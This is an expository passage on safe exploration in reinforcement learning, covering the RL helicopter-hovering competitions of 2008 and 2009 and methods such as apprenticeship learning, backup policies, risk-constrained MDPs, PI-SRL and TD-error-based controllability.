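A team from the Complutense University of Madrid instead learned during the test. It also used evolution, but every candidate flew in the test itself, where its losses counted. To limit the danger, the team started from the safe controller that came with the competition software and allowed only very small changes from one candidate to the next. For about the first third of the test, this agent kept pace with Amsterdam's. It then crashed three times, or once in every 5,000 flights, and came fourth.

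Madrid's result comes closest to showing how much these rules rewarded safe exploration. Its agent did more of what the organisers had hoped to encourage, with few accidents, but each early crash could take more than ten million points off its score. Ranking the entries by number of crashes would have given a different order. Only two entries never crashed, so at least one of the teams in second and third place must have crashed too, and it still finished ahead of Madrid.

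The ranking also depended on averaging the scores. In their later paper, Whiteson and colleagues discuss an alternative, estimating how likely one agent is to beat another in a randomly drawn task. This helps because averages can mislead when tasks use different reward scales, but it counts a disastrous loss the same as a narrow one. Madrid could then have lost at most three of its 15 comparisons with any rival because of its three crashes. For similar tasks that reflect a real uncertainty, such as the wind around a helicopter, Whiteson and colleagues lean towards the average. That seems the better choice for safety, because an average still reflects how bad the rare failures are.

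### Would more learning have paid?

After the contest, the organisers released 100 test winds, and the Amsterdam team used them to try a method that learned much more during a run. This later work complicates the conclusion, suggested by the winner's strategy, that the contest hardly tested learning.

The new method first flew one episode with a general-purpose policy that the team had bred in still air. From the recorded flight it built a model of how the helicopter moved, then bred a new policy inside the model. The model consisted of six equations whose form came from earlier helicopter research. The one for forward speed u was

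change in u = C × u + g + D + noise,

where C describes how the current speed affects the next change, g is the part of gravity that acts along the helicopter's forward axis when it tilts, and D is a constant. There is no term for wind. However, a helicopter that hovers in one place and keeps facing the same way feels a steady wind as a nearly constant push, so a suitable value of D can absorb it. Linear regression, the standard way to fit a straight line to data, found the values of C and D in a single pass.

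Data from one flight was so noisy that the model was sometimes wrong. Policies evolved in the model sometimes flew badly, and on average the method did worse than trying ten ready-made policies. The team then let the agent refit the model and evolve a new policy after every flight, until the latest policy did at least as well in flight as the model had predicted. This version usually needed only a few flights, and over full runs of 1,000 episodes it beat the method that had won the contest.

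So the scoring rewarded learning during the test. The Amsterdam team had wanted to use a model in the contest but had not built an accurate enough one in time. Even so, the agent had little to discover, because people had supplied the form of the equations and it only had to fill in the coefficients.

### Safe in which winds?

By the standard of the 2008 contest, a helicopter agent was safe if it did not crash in steady horizontal winds of up to 5 m/s along each axis. The test contained no storms, gusts, failing sensors or heavy loads. The winning agent had no rule for deciding whether a policy was too risky to try. It did not need to recognise danger because its designers had already evolved policies that could withstand these winds.

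Even within those limits, the contest was a small sample, because its 15,000 flights took place in only 15 winds. A method that would crash in 18% of all winds would still have a one-in-twenty chance of not crashing in any of the 15. The team later ran its policies in 100 more winds, which is better evidence, and reported that none of its specialised policies crashed in the 2008 task.

The designers had answered the complaint about storms in advance. In their 2009 paper, Whiteson and colleagues say that agents have to be robust only within the chosen set of tasks, Θ. Outside that set, method overfitting "can occur and is even encouraged" if it improves performance within the set. Anyone who cares about storms can add them to Θ, and the organisers can enlarge the set once agents approach the best possible score.

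Their later paper refines this by distinguishing fitting from overfitting. An agent is well fitted if it specialises in the conditions it will meet in use, even if it fails everywhere else. On this view, being unable to fly in a storm is not a defect in an agent that will never have to. An agent is overfitted if it specialises in the test at the expense of the conditions it will meet in use.

Nobody may know exactly what the real conditions will be. Whiteson and colleagues give the example of helicopters, where a designer may have only limited information about typical winds. An agent built around the test distribution could then do well in the test and badly in the field. They recommend keeping the distribution secret and releasing only a few sample tasks, as the organisers did in 2008. This stops teams from tailoring their agents to the exact limits of the test, but it doesn't help with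 a kind of wind the organisers left out, because the practice and test winds come from the same source.

They also suggest drawing the distribution itself at random, so that an agent might face a series of tasks from a calm region and then a series from a windy one. The agent would have to learn both the type of region and that day's wind conditions. They warn that this could take a prohibitive number of trials, and somebody would still have to decide which regions to include.

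The designers' answer is a reasonable defence of a benchmark, since no test can cover every condition, but it makes the meaning of "safe" depend on whoever chooses Θ and P. In 2008 that choice was too narrow even for the organisers' own purposes. Whiteson, who had helped to organise the contest, later acknowledged in the Amsterdam team's analysis, which he also worked on, that the task had varied too little. A single policy that survived every wind was easy to find, so an agent could collect all the flight data it wanted without risk, and one form of model fitted every task. For 2009 the organisers replaced the steady wind with one that changed during the flight.

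## Safe starting policies and emergency fallbacks

The Amsterdam agent could explore safely in 2008 because its designers had given it ten policies that already survived the winds in the test. Researchers with real helicopters relied for safety on a human pilot, who flew first and supplied the data. The learning program took the controls only once it had a model of the helicopter.

### What a pilot's flights can replace

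*Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) turned this practice into an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee. The paper responded to E³, a method by Kearns and Singh that deliberately steers towards states it cannot yet predict. After enough visits, E³ has an accurate model of every state it can reach and can compute a nearly optimal policy. For a helicopter, those states include the dives and spins that end in a crash. Abbeel and Ng add that the same method might blow up a chemical plant.

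Their own algorithm has no exploration step:

1. A teacher performs the task several times while the program records the states and actions.
2. The program fits a model to all the flights recorded so far and computes the best policy for that model.
3. It flies this policy on the real machine. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the new flights to its data and goes back to step 2.

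The proof goes roughly as follows. The model is accurate wherever the teacher often flew, so it predicts the teacher's score correctly. The new policy scores at least as well as the teacher in the model, because the program could have chosen the teacher's policy instead. If the new policy then does much worse in the air, the model must have been wrong about some of the states the policy passed through, and the flight supplies data about those states. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model has no important errors left.

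One lemma explains why the program can remain ignorant of crashes. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are within ε of the truth for some set of states and actions, and a policy strays outside that set with probability at most η. Then the predicted and actual returns of the policy differ by at most

H² × ε × R_max + η × H × R_max,

where H is the number of steps and R_max the largest possible reward for one step. States that the policy almost never visits hardly affect this bound, so the model can be hopelessly wrong about them.

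The theorem guarantees, with high probability, a final policy nearly as good as the teacher's after a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. That number can still be enormous. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions and ten steps, the proof uses about 17 trillion demonstrations to get within one step's maximum reward of the teacher with 95% confidence. The number also grows with the cube of R_max, so it becomes far larger when the range of rewards is wide, for example because crashes carry a heavy penalty.

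In practice the method needed very little data. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used it on a real XCell Tempest, the helicopter that the competition simulated, and never needed more than three rounds. For flips and rolls, five minutes of the pilot's flying gave them a good enough model at the first attempt. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng used twenty minutes of general flying plus about ten demonstrations of each new manoeuvre, and could teach a helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour.

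The theorem limits how many policies fall short of the teacher, but not how much damage they do, and any of them could crash the helicopter. For safety, Abbeel and Ng rely on experience. They argue that a policy designed to fly well tends to be gentler than one designed to explore, and they report that none of the dozens of policies they had flown deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth.

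The method also leaves some exploration to the pilot. The five minutes of data for the flips came from frequency sweeps, a standard procedure in which the pilot moves each control back and forth at varying speeds to measure how the helicopter responds. The pilot usually knows when to stop, but the first crash in Abbeel and Ng's work happened during this kind of exploration, when a pilot pushed the sticks through their extreme ranges and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

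### A controller in place of the pilot

In place of a pilot, the competition used the baseline policy, a safe but imprecise controller supplied with the software. It calculated the controls from the helicopter's measurements using a simple linear formula.

The Amsterdam team measured how much this baseline policy helped as a starting point for evolving neural networks. It ran 400 evolutionary searches, half starting from blank weights and half from weights that reproduced the baseline policy. The searches that started from the baseline policy improved much faster. With the team's more elaborate networks, most searches from blank weights eventually reached a similar level, but a few got stuck with policies so bad that they greatly worsened the average.

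*Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Martín H. and de Lope, 2009) presents the evolutionary method behind the Madrid agent of 2008, which also started from the baseline policy and still crashed three times. Policies close to a safe one can be unsafe, so an agent that keeps learning also needs a way to detect danger and recover from it.

### When to turn back

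In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and two colleagues at Siemens worked out what an agent would need to explore safely in industrial plants, where its experiments could wreck expensive equipment. Their agent has a safety function, which estimates how dangerous an action is, and a backup policy, which brings the system back to safety when the agent no longer knows a safe action.

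Their definitions start from a threshold. A transition is fatal if its reward falls below a chosen value τ, and no amount of reward elsewhere can make up for it. In the competition, by contrast, enough good hovering could pay for a crash. They then classify states by what the agent can still do:

| State | Definition |
|---|---|
| Supercritical | No policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal transition |
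| Critical | A policy can still guarantee it, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state |
| Safe | No available action is fatal or can lead to a supercritical state |

An agent in a safe state can make any single mistake and still recover, but in a critical state one wrong action may be fatal. A cyclist rolling downhill towards an icy bend is in a critical state while there is still room to brake. Once the bike is going too fast to stop before the ice, the state is supercritical, even though the cyclist is still upright.

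Hans and colleagues tested their ideas on a small simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but it also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the agent can raise the fuel level by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone. The new level determines the humming and the reward:

new humming = the larger of 2 × fuel × old humming and fuel / 5

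reward = 4 × fuel² − ((humming − fuel / 5) / 5)²

A reward below −1 is fatal. Suppose the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 5. The reward in this state is 2.3, about twice the average that the best policy earns, but the turbine can no longer be saved. Even if the agent starts cutting fuel immediately, the humming rises to 8.5 and then to 13.6, while the reward drops to 0.1 and then to −4.7.

A useful safety function has to account for rewards beyond the next step. Hans and colleagues propose one that estimates the lowest reward that would occur if the agent took a given action and then followed the backup policy. If that estimate is above the threshold, the agent may try the action. The agent explores in layers, trying every apparently safe action in the states it already knows before moving on to the states it has just discovered.

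The backup policy can be an existing controller, which many plants already have. Otherwise the agent can learn one from recorded data, with a different goal from the usual one. Instead of the sum of future rewards, it maximises the worst single reward still to come:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

The inner minimum is the lower of the reward for the next step and the worst reward the agent would face afterwards if it acted as well as possible. The outer minimum selects the least favourable next state. An agent following a policy based on Q gives up any amount of ordinary reward to raise the worst reward it could receive.

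The quality of the backup policy determines how much the agent can explore. In one experiment, Hans and colleagues supplied a simple rule that raised the fuel level up to 0.4 and lowered it above that. In another, the agent learned a backup policy from 324 steps recorded by a teacher. Neither agent caused a fatal transition, but the one with the learned backup explored a smaller area. Its backup was worse at keeping the minimum reward high, so the agent ruled out actions that a better backup could have handled.

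The method requires that safe policies exist and that exploration start in a safe state. Hans and colleagues tested it on an easy problem with two measurements, three actions and no randomness. A helicopter has more measurements, and its movements are partly random. They left open how to handle systems with many measurements and how to estimate the errors of a learned safety function.

### The Amsterdam agent of 2009

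The agent that the Amsterdam team entered in 2009 also had a way to detect danger and a policy to fall back on, though both were simpler than those in the turbine study. The team added them because the new wind had broken its earlier methods. Along each horizontal axis, the wind at time t was

wind = amplitude × sin(frequency × t + phase) + centre.

The wind speed oscillated around a centre between 0 and 5 m/s, with an amplitude of up to 5 m/s, so it could peak at 10 m/s, twice the previous year's limit. The winds that oscillated fastest went through ten cycles a second. The agent made only ten decisions a second, so it could not respond to each gust.

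In this wind, ready-made policies (the bold method) sometimes crashed, and policies evolved in a learned model (the cautious method) hovered imprecisely. A constant in the model's equations had accounted for steady wind, but it could not account for wind that kept changing. The organisers kept the wind formula secret during the contest. The team guessed at better equations, for example by assuming a steady vertical wind, but none helped.

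The new agent combined the two methods. Each test run of 1,000 episodes began like this:

1. The agent flew one episode with each of two trusted policies. The team had evolved each for a different training wind and had never seen either crash in the other training winds.
2. It fitted a model to the data from those two flights.
3. It evolved three new policies in the model, each in a separate search because a search sometimes produced a bad policy, and flew one episode with each.
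4. It chose the best of the five policies for the rest of the run.

Ten times a second, an alarm checked whether the helicopter's position was beyond ±0.5 metres, its velocity beyond ±0.5 metres per second or its rate of rotation beyond ±0.5 radians per second on any axis. If so, the team's generic policy, a controller for still air, took over. After the episode, the agent discarded the policy that had set off the alarm, evolved a replacement in the model and used it until that one also set off the alarm.

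These limits were strict. Half a metre is a fortieth of the crash distance, and half a metre per second is a tenth of the crash speed. Even so, a helicopter that suddenly lost all its lift would go from the alarm speed to the crash speed in under half a second, enough time for four or five decisions.

The Amsterdam alarm was much cruder than the safety function that Hans and colleagues had proposed. Their function checks before an action whether the backup policy could still cope with the result. The alarm reacted only after the helicopter had left a fixed box, and its designers assumed that the generic policy could bring the helicopter back.

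In 80 practice runs before the contest, the combined agent scored better on average than either of its component methods. In one run, the helicopter was heading for a crash when the alarm went off, and the generic policy saved it. A crash would have erased the agent's advantage in average score. The team reported no other real emergency from those runs.

### Nineteen good runs and a crash

Three entries completed the 2009 test, and the Amsterdam agent was the best for the first 19 of the 20 runs. Its closest rival, an updated version of the Madrid agent, lost 85% more reward over those runs. In the third episode of the twentieth run, the Amsterdam agent tried the first of its newly evolved policies. The helicopter went out of range, the alarm went off and the generic policy took over, but that policy could not steady the helicopter. The penalty for the crash was larger than the lead the agent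 had built up over 19,000 flights, so the Madrid agent won.

The team then flew more runs to find out whether it had been unlucky.

| Amsterdam agent | Crashes per run | Chance of at least one crash in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made policies only | 2.67% | 42% |
| Combined agent, generic policy as fallback | 1% | 18% |
| Combined agent, baseline policy as fallback | none in 300 runs | unknown, but probably under 18% |

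The team's published crash rates for the first two agents don't match its reported number of runs. The team reports 60 runs for each agent, three in each of the contest's 20 winds, but a single crash in 60 runs would already give a rate of 1.67%. The published rates fit 3 and 8 crashes in 300 runs, the number used for the third agent.

If 300 is right, the combined agent's advantage over ready-made policies is uncertain. Two equally safe agents that crashed 11 times in total would show a split of 8 to 3 or more uneven over a fifth of the time. The combined agent also had no advantage in total reward over full runs. It fell back on the generic policy more often, which made it less precise, and by the end of a run this had cancelled out the benefit of fewer crashes.

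So the agent was moderately unlucky to crash in the contest, but the Amsterdam team did not consider the result a fluke. The Madrid agent's average score in the contest was better than the combined agent's average in the later runs. It is harder to say how safe the Madrid agent was. The Madrid team shared its source code, but the agent's behaviour also depended on network weights from an improvised training programme before the contest. The team could supply neither the weights nor enough detail to recreate them. The remaining evidence is 20 runs without a crash, and an agent that crashed in 14% of runs would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing 20 runs safely. The Amsterdam team thought frequent crashes unlikely, since the Madrid agent had also survived the wind in which Amsterdam's agent had crashed.

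### Staying out of trouble and getting out of it

The Amsterdam team examined the runs that had ended in a crash and found that the alarm had gone off well in advance. It concluded that the fallback was the weak point.

The generic policy's record did not establish whether it could recover a helicopter that another policy had already put in danger, which is what a fallback has to do. It had looked like a safe choice because, flown by itself, it did not crash in any of the winds. But every episode starts with the helicopter motionless at the target, and a policy that keeps it near there rarely gets into a dangerous state.

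Hans and colleagues had defined a safe policy as one that chooses only safe actions in safe states and leads back to a safe state from every critical one. The Amsterdam team had good evidence only that the generic policy met the first condition.

The team replaced the generic policy with the baseline policy that came with the competition software. The baseline hovers less precisely, but its designers had built it to avoid crashing, whereas the generic policy had been evolved to score highly in still air. With the baseline as fallback, the agent did not crash in 300 runs, and its average score roughly matched Madrid's in the contest. These results alone are weak evidence that the baseline is safer, because if both fallbacks were equally safe, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three crashes happened with the generic policy. The team's explanation of the crashes makes the evidence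 more convincing.

The team had chosen the generic policy because in practice it scored better and seemed just as safe, and they later blamed training winds that were "misleadingly easy". That can only be part of the explanation, because the training winds were harder for the ready-made policies, which crashed in about 10% of runs there and 2.67% in the later tests. Another likely reason is that the 80 practice runs contained only one emergency, so they barely tested the fallback. Simulated flights that began in a dangerous state would have tested it much more thoroughly.

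Researchers are still working on better fallbacks. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses several backup policies and trains an additional one by reinforcement learning. Each backup policy keeps the system safe only from certain states, and the additional policy enlarges the region where the agent can explore with guaranteed safety.

### When no policy is safe

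The 2009 wind was harder, but some policies could still survive it in every test, so an agent could start safely. The Amsterdam team removed this safe start in its own harder version, the fully generalized helicopter task, in which the helicopter itself changes between runs.

The task has no wind, but each run draws new values for twelve numbers in the equations of motion, such as how quickly the helicopter loses speed. Each number comes from a normal distribution centered on its usual value, with a standard deviation of 30% of that value. If the draws are independent, about one helicopter in a hundred has all twelve numbers within 30% of their usual values, and more than two in five have at least one number off by over 60%.

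The team had to choose this spread carefully. Below 20%, evolution could find a good general-purpose policy by testing each candidate in a single flight. At 30%, each candidate needed at least five flights, each with a different helicopter. With a much larger spread, even the best general-purpose policy would have crashed too often to collect any data. The team settled on a task in which every policy was risky but some were good enough to use.

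The agent again learned a model from its own flights, so the first flight of each run, with a general-purpose policy, was the dangerous one. The team compared three ways of finding that policy, with 100 runs each:

- Evolving it for the standard helicopter only, which had been good enough in the contests, gave poor results because the policy often crashed other helicopters.
- Testing each candidate on five random helicopters was only marginally better, and the difference could easily be chance. So many test flights went to hopeless candidates that the search had made too little progress after 500,000 of them.
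- The selection race, which gives extra flights only to candidates whose rank is still in doubt, did much better than evolving for the standard helicopter (p = 0.04). Its advantage over the fixed number of tests was less certain (p = 0.07).

Even the best method left some risk, and the team had given the agent something contest entrants lacked, the exact distribution from which the helicopters were drawn. The agent could therefore crash any number of practice helicopters, which varied in the same way as the test helicopters, before its first real test. With a wrong idea of how helicopters vary, it would have chosen its first policy for the wrong set of machines.

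The task also reveals a gap in the preconditions that Hans and colleagues set out. They may well hold here, since each run starts with the helicopter hovering perfectly and a safe policy probably exists for most of the helicopters. But the agent can only find out which helicopter it has by flying it, and a policy that is safe for one may crash another. A method of this kind therefore needs a safe policy that the agent can identify before its first action, which is a much stronger requirement than that a safe policy exists.

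Abbeel and Ng relied on a pilot to fill this gap. Their proof requires only that early flights pass through the states a good policy would visit, so that the first model is accurate there. Some bad demonstrations would meet that requirement. But someone still has to survive those flights, and a pilot who can already handle the particular machine is in effect the safe policy that the fully generalized task does not provide.

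## Counting crashes separately from reward

The Amsterdam team judged its fallback policies by how often they crashed, but the contest ranked entrants by points alone. A poor total could result from a single crash or thousands of sloppy flights, so some researchers counted crashes separately.

### Risk as a probability

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, begin with a set of error states. Entering one ends the episode and counts as damage. They define the risk of a policy in a state s as

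ρ(s) = P(the agent enters an error state | it starts in s and follows the policy).

This definition does not use reward, which appears only in the value V(s), the expected return from s under the same policy.

An agent can learn risk the same way it learns value. Besides the reward, it receives a signal that is 1 when it enters an error state and 0 otherwise. The signals in an episode add up to 1 if the episode ended in an error and 0 if it didn't, so the average of these totals over many episodes estimates the probability of an error.

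Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think subtracting a penalty for explosions from it is inappropriate when human lives are at stake. They also have a practical objection to large penalties. An agent trained with one will generally avoid explosions, but no one can tell from its score how likely an explosion still is.

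Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning had looked at how much the return varied or how bad it could get. Geibel and Wysotzki use a storage tank to show how this can miss the danger. The tank feeds a distillation column, and in each of 16 steps the agent sets the outflow, which should be close to 0.8. The inflow is random, and the tank's level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Because the reward depends only on the outflow, an agent that always chooses 0.8 gets a perfect return in every run, with no variation and no bad outcomes to measure. Given the experiment's figures for the inflow, however, this policy would leave the tank too full or too empty in roughly four runs out of ten. Geibel and Wysotzki also tried an older method with an adjustable aversion to bad returns, but changing the setting made no difference.

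Their own method scores a policy by

ξV(s) − ρ(s),

where the weight ξ is zero or more. If ξ = 0, reward doesn't matter and the agent looks for the policy with the lowest risk. If ξ is very large, reward decides almost everything, and risk matters only between policies that earn the same.

The user doesn't have to choose ξ. Instead, the user sets the highest acceptable risk, and the algorithm searches for a suitable weight:

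1. It starts with ξ = 0 and learns a policy with the lowest risk it can find.
2. It raises ξ slightly and learns again, starting from its previous estimates.
3. It repeats this until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit, and keeps the best policy that stayed within it.

They tried this on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges. One goal was right beside the error states and the other was in the far corner. Reaching either goal earned 1 point, discounted for later arrival, and 21% of moves went in a wrong direction. The limit on risk was 13%. The policy with the highest value, 0.46 on average, exceeded the limit when starting from two squares. The policy with the lowest risk stayed within the limit from every square and had a value of 0.442, about 4% lower. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between the two that also stayed within the limit from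 every square.

Reducing risk worsened performance more in the tank task. When Geibel and Wysotzki tightened the risk limit from 20% to 10%, the average squared error in the outflow rose from 0.0076 to 0.02. In a harder version, where the agent also had to control the concentrations of two substances, the lowest risk it achieved was 6.2%. A user who had set a limit of 5% would have learned in the first step that the method couldn't meet it. With a penalty in the reward, the user wouldn't learn this, because some policy always has the highest score, whether or not it meets the limit.

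### A price, a weight and a limit

Geibel and Wysotzki's problem is a special case of a constrained MDP, the subject of Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Altman considers a controller with several aims, such as short delays and high throughput, which optimises one of them while keeping the others within limits. In reinforcement learning terms, a constrained MDP adds a cost function C and a limit d to the usual parts of an MDP. The agent looks for a policy that

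maximises the expected sum of rewards, subject to: expected sum of costs ≤ d.

If the cost is 1 for entering an error state and 0 for everything else, the expected sum of costs is the risk.

Suppose a cyclist can choose between three routes to work on an icy morning.

| Route | Minutes | Minutes saved | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat road | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| Bridge | 42 | 3 | 1% |
| Hill | 35 | 10 | 2% |

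If the reward counts a crash as 1,000 lost minutes, the flat road scores 0, the bridge 3 − 10 = −7 and the hill 10 − 20 = −10, so the cyclist takes the flat road. If it counts a crash as 100 lost minutes, the scores are 0, 2 and 8, so the cyclist takes the hill.

With a weight of ξ = 0.001, the scores are 0, −0.007 and −0.01. Each is one thousandth of the score under a penalty of 1,000 minutes, so the cyclist makes the same choice. With ξ = 0.01, the cyclist takes the hill, as with a penalty of 100 minutes.

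**Limit.** If the cyclist accepts a risk of at most 1%, the hill is out and the bridge is the fastest route left.

Geibel and Wysotzki show that weighting by ξ is equivalent to adding a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, if the agent discounts future risk and future reward at the same rate. The weight of 0.64 in their grid corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6 points. In the helicopter contest, the penalty of 10.5 million points for an immediate crash corresponds to a weight of about one ten-millionth. Few people could have guessed that 1.6 points was the right penalty for a limit of 13%, which is a good reason to let an algorithm find it.

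A limit can also lead to choices that no penalty would produce. The cyclist takes the hill when the penalty is below 500 minutes per crash and the flat road when it is above 500, but never the bridge. Tossing a coin between the hill and the flat road is better than taking the bridge, since it saves 5 minutes on average with the same 1% risk. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that the best policy under limits may need such randomness. With one limit, there is an optimal policy that needs at most one more action than a policy without randomness.

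Geibel and Wysotzki excluded random choices, partly to keep the agent predictable. This seems sensible for a chemical plant, where few operators would want to choose randomly between a safe setting and a dangerous one. But their method can miss the best policy. It would never find the bridge, because it only considers policies that are optimal for some weight.

A crash penalty and a crash limit can also lead to different choices when circumstances change. Suppose a new path shortens the hill route to 20 minutes but leaves the ice where it was. The hill now saves 25 minutes. With a penalty of 1,000 minutes per crash, its 2% crash risk subtracts 20, so it scores 25 − 20 = 5 and beats the other two routes. The cyclist now accepts the risk because the reward is larger. A 1% limit on crash risk would still rule out the hill, however much time it saved.

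A limit still involves comparing crashes with reward, though. A cyclist who took the flat road instead of the hill used to give up 10 minutes to avoid a 2% risk of crashing, or 500 minutes per crash avoided. With the new path, that figure is 1,250 minutes. A fixed penalty keeps the value of a crash constant and lets the number of crashes change, whereas a fixed limit does the opposite. Knox and colleagues, who wanted to express crashes in money, would have good reason to prefer the penalty. But anyone can check a limit by counting crashes, without knowing how the designers scaled the reward.

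Whoever sets the risk limit has to consider how often the agent will run. A cyclist with a 1% risk of crashing on each ride has an 87% chance of crashing at least once in 200 rides.

Geibel and Wysotzki's limit also applies to the agent's final policy, and the agent has to enter error states to learn the risk. Entering them doesn't matter in a simulated tank. When García and Fernández adapted the method to the helicopter task, the agent needed about 3,000 flights to learn the risk, and crashes became much rarer only after that. In a business simulation, the agent didn't go bankrupt often enough to learn the risk at all.

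### Staying close to stored experience

García and Fernández wanted an agent that could recognise danger before its first crash. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), treats any state far from the agent's past experience as risky. It needs a baseline policy that is safe but not very good, and it begins by copying that policy.

The obvious way to copy a policy failed in the helicopter task. The method was to record everything the policy did and then, in each new state, repeat what it did in the most similar recorded state. Even with 600,000 recorded decisions from 100 flights, the copy crashed constantly. Small errors added up until the helicopter was in a state unlike any in the recording, where the nearest example was no help.

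PI-SRL fills its memory more selectively. Each stored case consists of a state, an action and an estimate of the return from there. In a new state, the program measures the distance to the nearest case,

distance = √( sum of squared differences between the two states' measurements ).

If the distance is below a threshold θ, the copy uses the action from that case. Otherwise the baseline chooses the action, and the program stores the result as a new case, so the memory grows where the copy had no good example to follow. For the helicopter, θ was 0.3, the average distance between consecutive states when the baseline was flying. The memory held at most 49,735 cases, and when it was full, the program threw out the least used ones. The finished copy lost about 9% more reward per flight than the baseline and did not crash.

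The agent then tries to improve on the copy:

1. In a familiar state, it takes the stored action and adds a small random change to each control. The typical size of the change is σ.
2. In an unfamiliar state, it hands control to the baseline until it is back in a familiar one.
3. After the flight, it compares the total reward with that of its best flight so far. If the new total is more than 5% worse, it learns nothing from the flight.
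4. Otherwise it replaces stored actions with changed ones that turned out better than expected, and adds the unfamiliar states, with the baseline's actions, to its memory.

PI-SRL sets risk to 0 if the nearest case is within θ and to 1 otherwise, so nobody has to specify which states are errors. The Amsterdam alarm of 2009 also handed control to a safer policy, but it used a fixed box that its designers had drawn around the target. PI-SRL bases its boundary on the agent's experience and moves it as the agent learns.

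The user controls the danger by setting σ. With σ = 0 the agent tries nothing new, and with a large σ it often enters unfamiliar states. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too great.

### More points and more crashes

In their helicopter experiment, García and Fernández ran each method ten times for 5,000 flights and recorded the average reward and the average number of crashes separately.

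| Method | Total reward | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 winner's method | −71.3 million | Many more than PI-SRL |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.009 | −75.7 million | Few |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.0009 | −180.1 million | None |

Of the three settings, those with fewer crashes earned less reward. Even so, PI-SRL's crash-free setting lost less than half of the about 390 million points that the baseline it started from would have lost over the same number of flights.

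García and Fernández argue that the winner of the contest must also have kept crashes down indirectly, because the penalty for each crash is so large. An agent that crashed constantly could not have won, but their own results show that reward is only loosely tied to the number of crashes. The winner's method led PI-SRL by 4.4 million points. Under the official rules, one extra crash per run with a little over four minutes of flight left would have cancelled that lead. The benefit of recording crashes separately is that the counts don't depend on the size of the penalty, as the ranking by reward does.

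The length of the experiment also affects the comparison. The winner's method crashed only early in learning, while PI-SRL crashed later, so PI-SRL might have lost some of its advantage over a much longer run. An engineer with a good simulator might also prefer early crashes, because they could happen in the simulator before the real helicopter took off.

Reward and safety don't always conflict this much. In the car-parking task, PI-SRL's best-scoring setting got more reward and had fewer collisions than the contest winner's method. Raising σ further led to more collisions and less reward. A lower σ avoided all collisions but parked only slightly better than the baseline.

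The result was even clearer in SIMBA, a business simulator in which the agent managed a virtual company against five programmed competitors. The agent set ten quantities, such as prices and advertising, in each of up to 52 rounds, and the company went bankrupt if its losses exceeded 10% of its net assets. Over 100 episodes, PI-SRL with a fairly large σ earned the highest total, 6,694, and had fewer bankruptcies than the contest winner's method or the adapted version of Geibel and Wysotzki's. With smaller values of σ, PI-SRL avoided bankruptcy altogether but earned less.

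### Danger as surprise

In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, Gehring and Precup (2013) measured danger by how badly the agent predicted what would happen. They reasoned that, to stay safe, an agent should look for states where it can easily predict the effects of its actions.

Many reinforcement learning agents already calculate the necessary quantity. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of its return if it takes action a in state s. After one step it has received a reward r and reached a new state s′, where it will take action a′, so it can compare the old estimate with a better-informed one:

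δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

This difference is the temporal-difference error. Gehring and Precup define the controllability of an action as minus the average size of the error,

C(s, a) = −E|δ|,

and their agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ωC(s, a). Suppose one action promises 12 points with an average error of 5, and another promises 10 points with an average error of 1. With ω = 0 the agent takes the first. With ω = 1 the scores are 7 and 9, and it takes the more predictable one.

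They first tested this on a grid with slippery patches. The agent lost 1 point for an ordinary step and received a random number of points between −12 and 10 for a step out of a slippery square. The average of that range is also −1, so crossing a patch was no worse in the long run. The agent learned where the patches were, improved faster than an ordinary agent and had less variable results. The experiment shows that the agent can avoid randomness, but the grid had no error states in Geibel and Wysotzki's sense.

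The helicopter task was a better test of safety, because unpredictable flying can end in a crash. Gehring and Precup gave the agent four possible settings for each control, or 256 combinations, and measured how long it stayed in the air. Over 50 runs, agents that took controllability into account learned to fly significantly longer than those that didn't. With ω = 50, the agent improved dramatically at first, but became too cautious to explore and ended with a worse policy than it could have found. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering ω gradually.

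They attribute the benefit to the task, in which a single bad action can crash a helicopter but staying in the air takes many good ones. An agent also loses little by passing up an uncertain action, because it will usually return to the same situation and can try the action then.

Other researchers use the same error for the opposite purpose. The method in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (2019), whose published version cites Gehring and Precup, sends the agent to states where it predicts reward badly, because it may find better rewards there. The method in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) also explores by maximizing the error. A large error indicates that the agent has something to learn, but whether it should explore there depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the error alone doesn't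 measure.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

PI-SRL and controllability are both substitutes for knowing where the error states are. PI-SRL assumes that every error state is unfamiliar. If so, an agent that stays in familiar states is safe, although it will also avoid many harmless unfamiliar states.

García and Fernández found a case where keeping to known actions did not keep the agent safe. They trained the parking agent with a small random error in the steering, then tripled the error and set σ to 0 so that the agent did not explore. With the same memory that had previously produced no collisions, the agent now collided repeatedly, because the stored actions had been safe for a car that steered more accurately.

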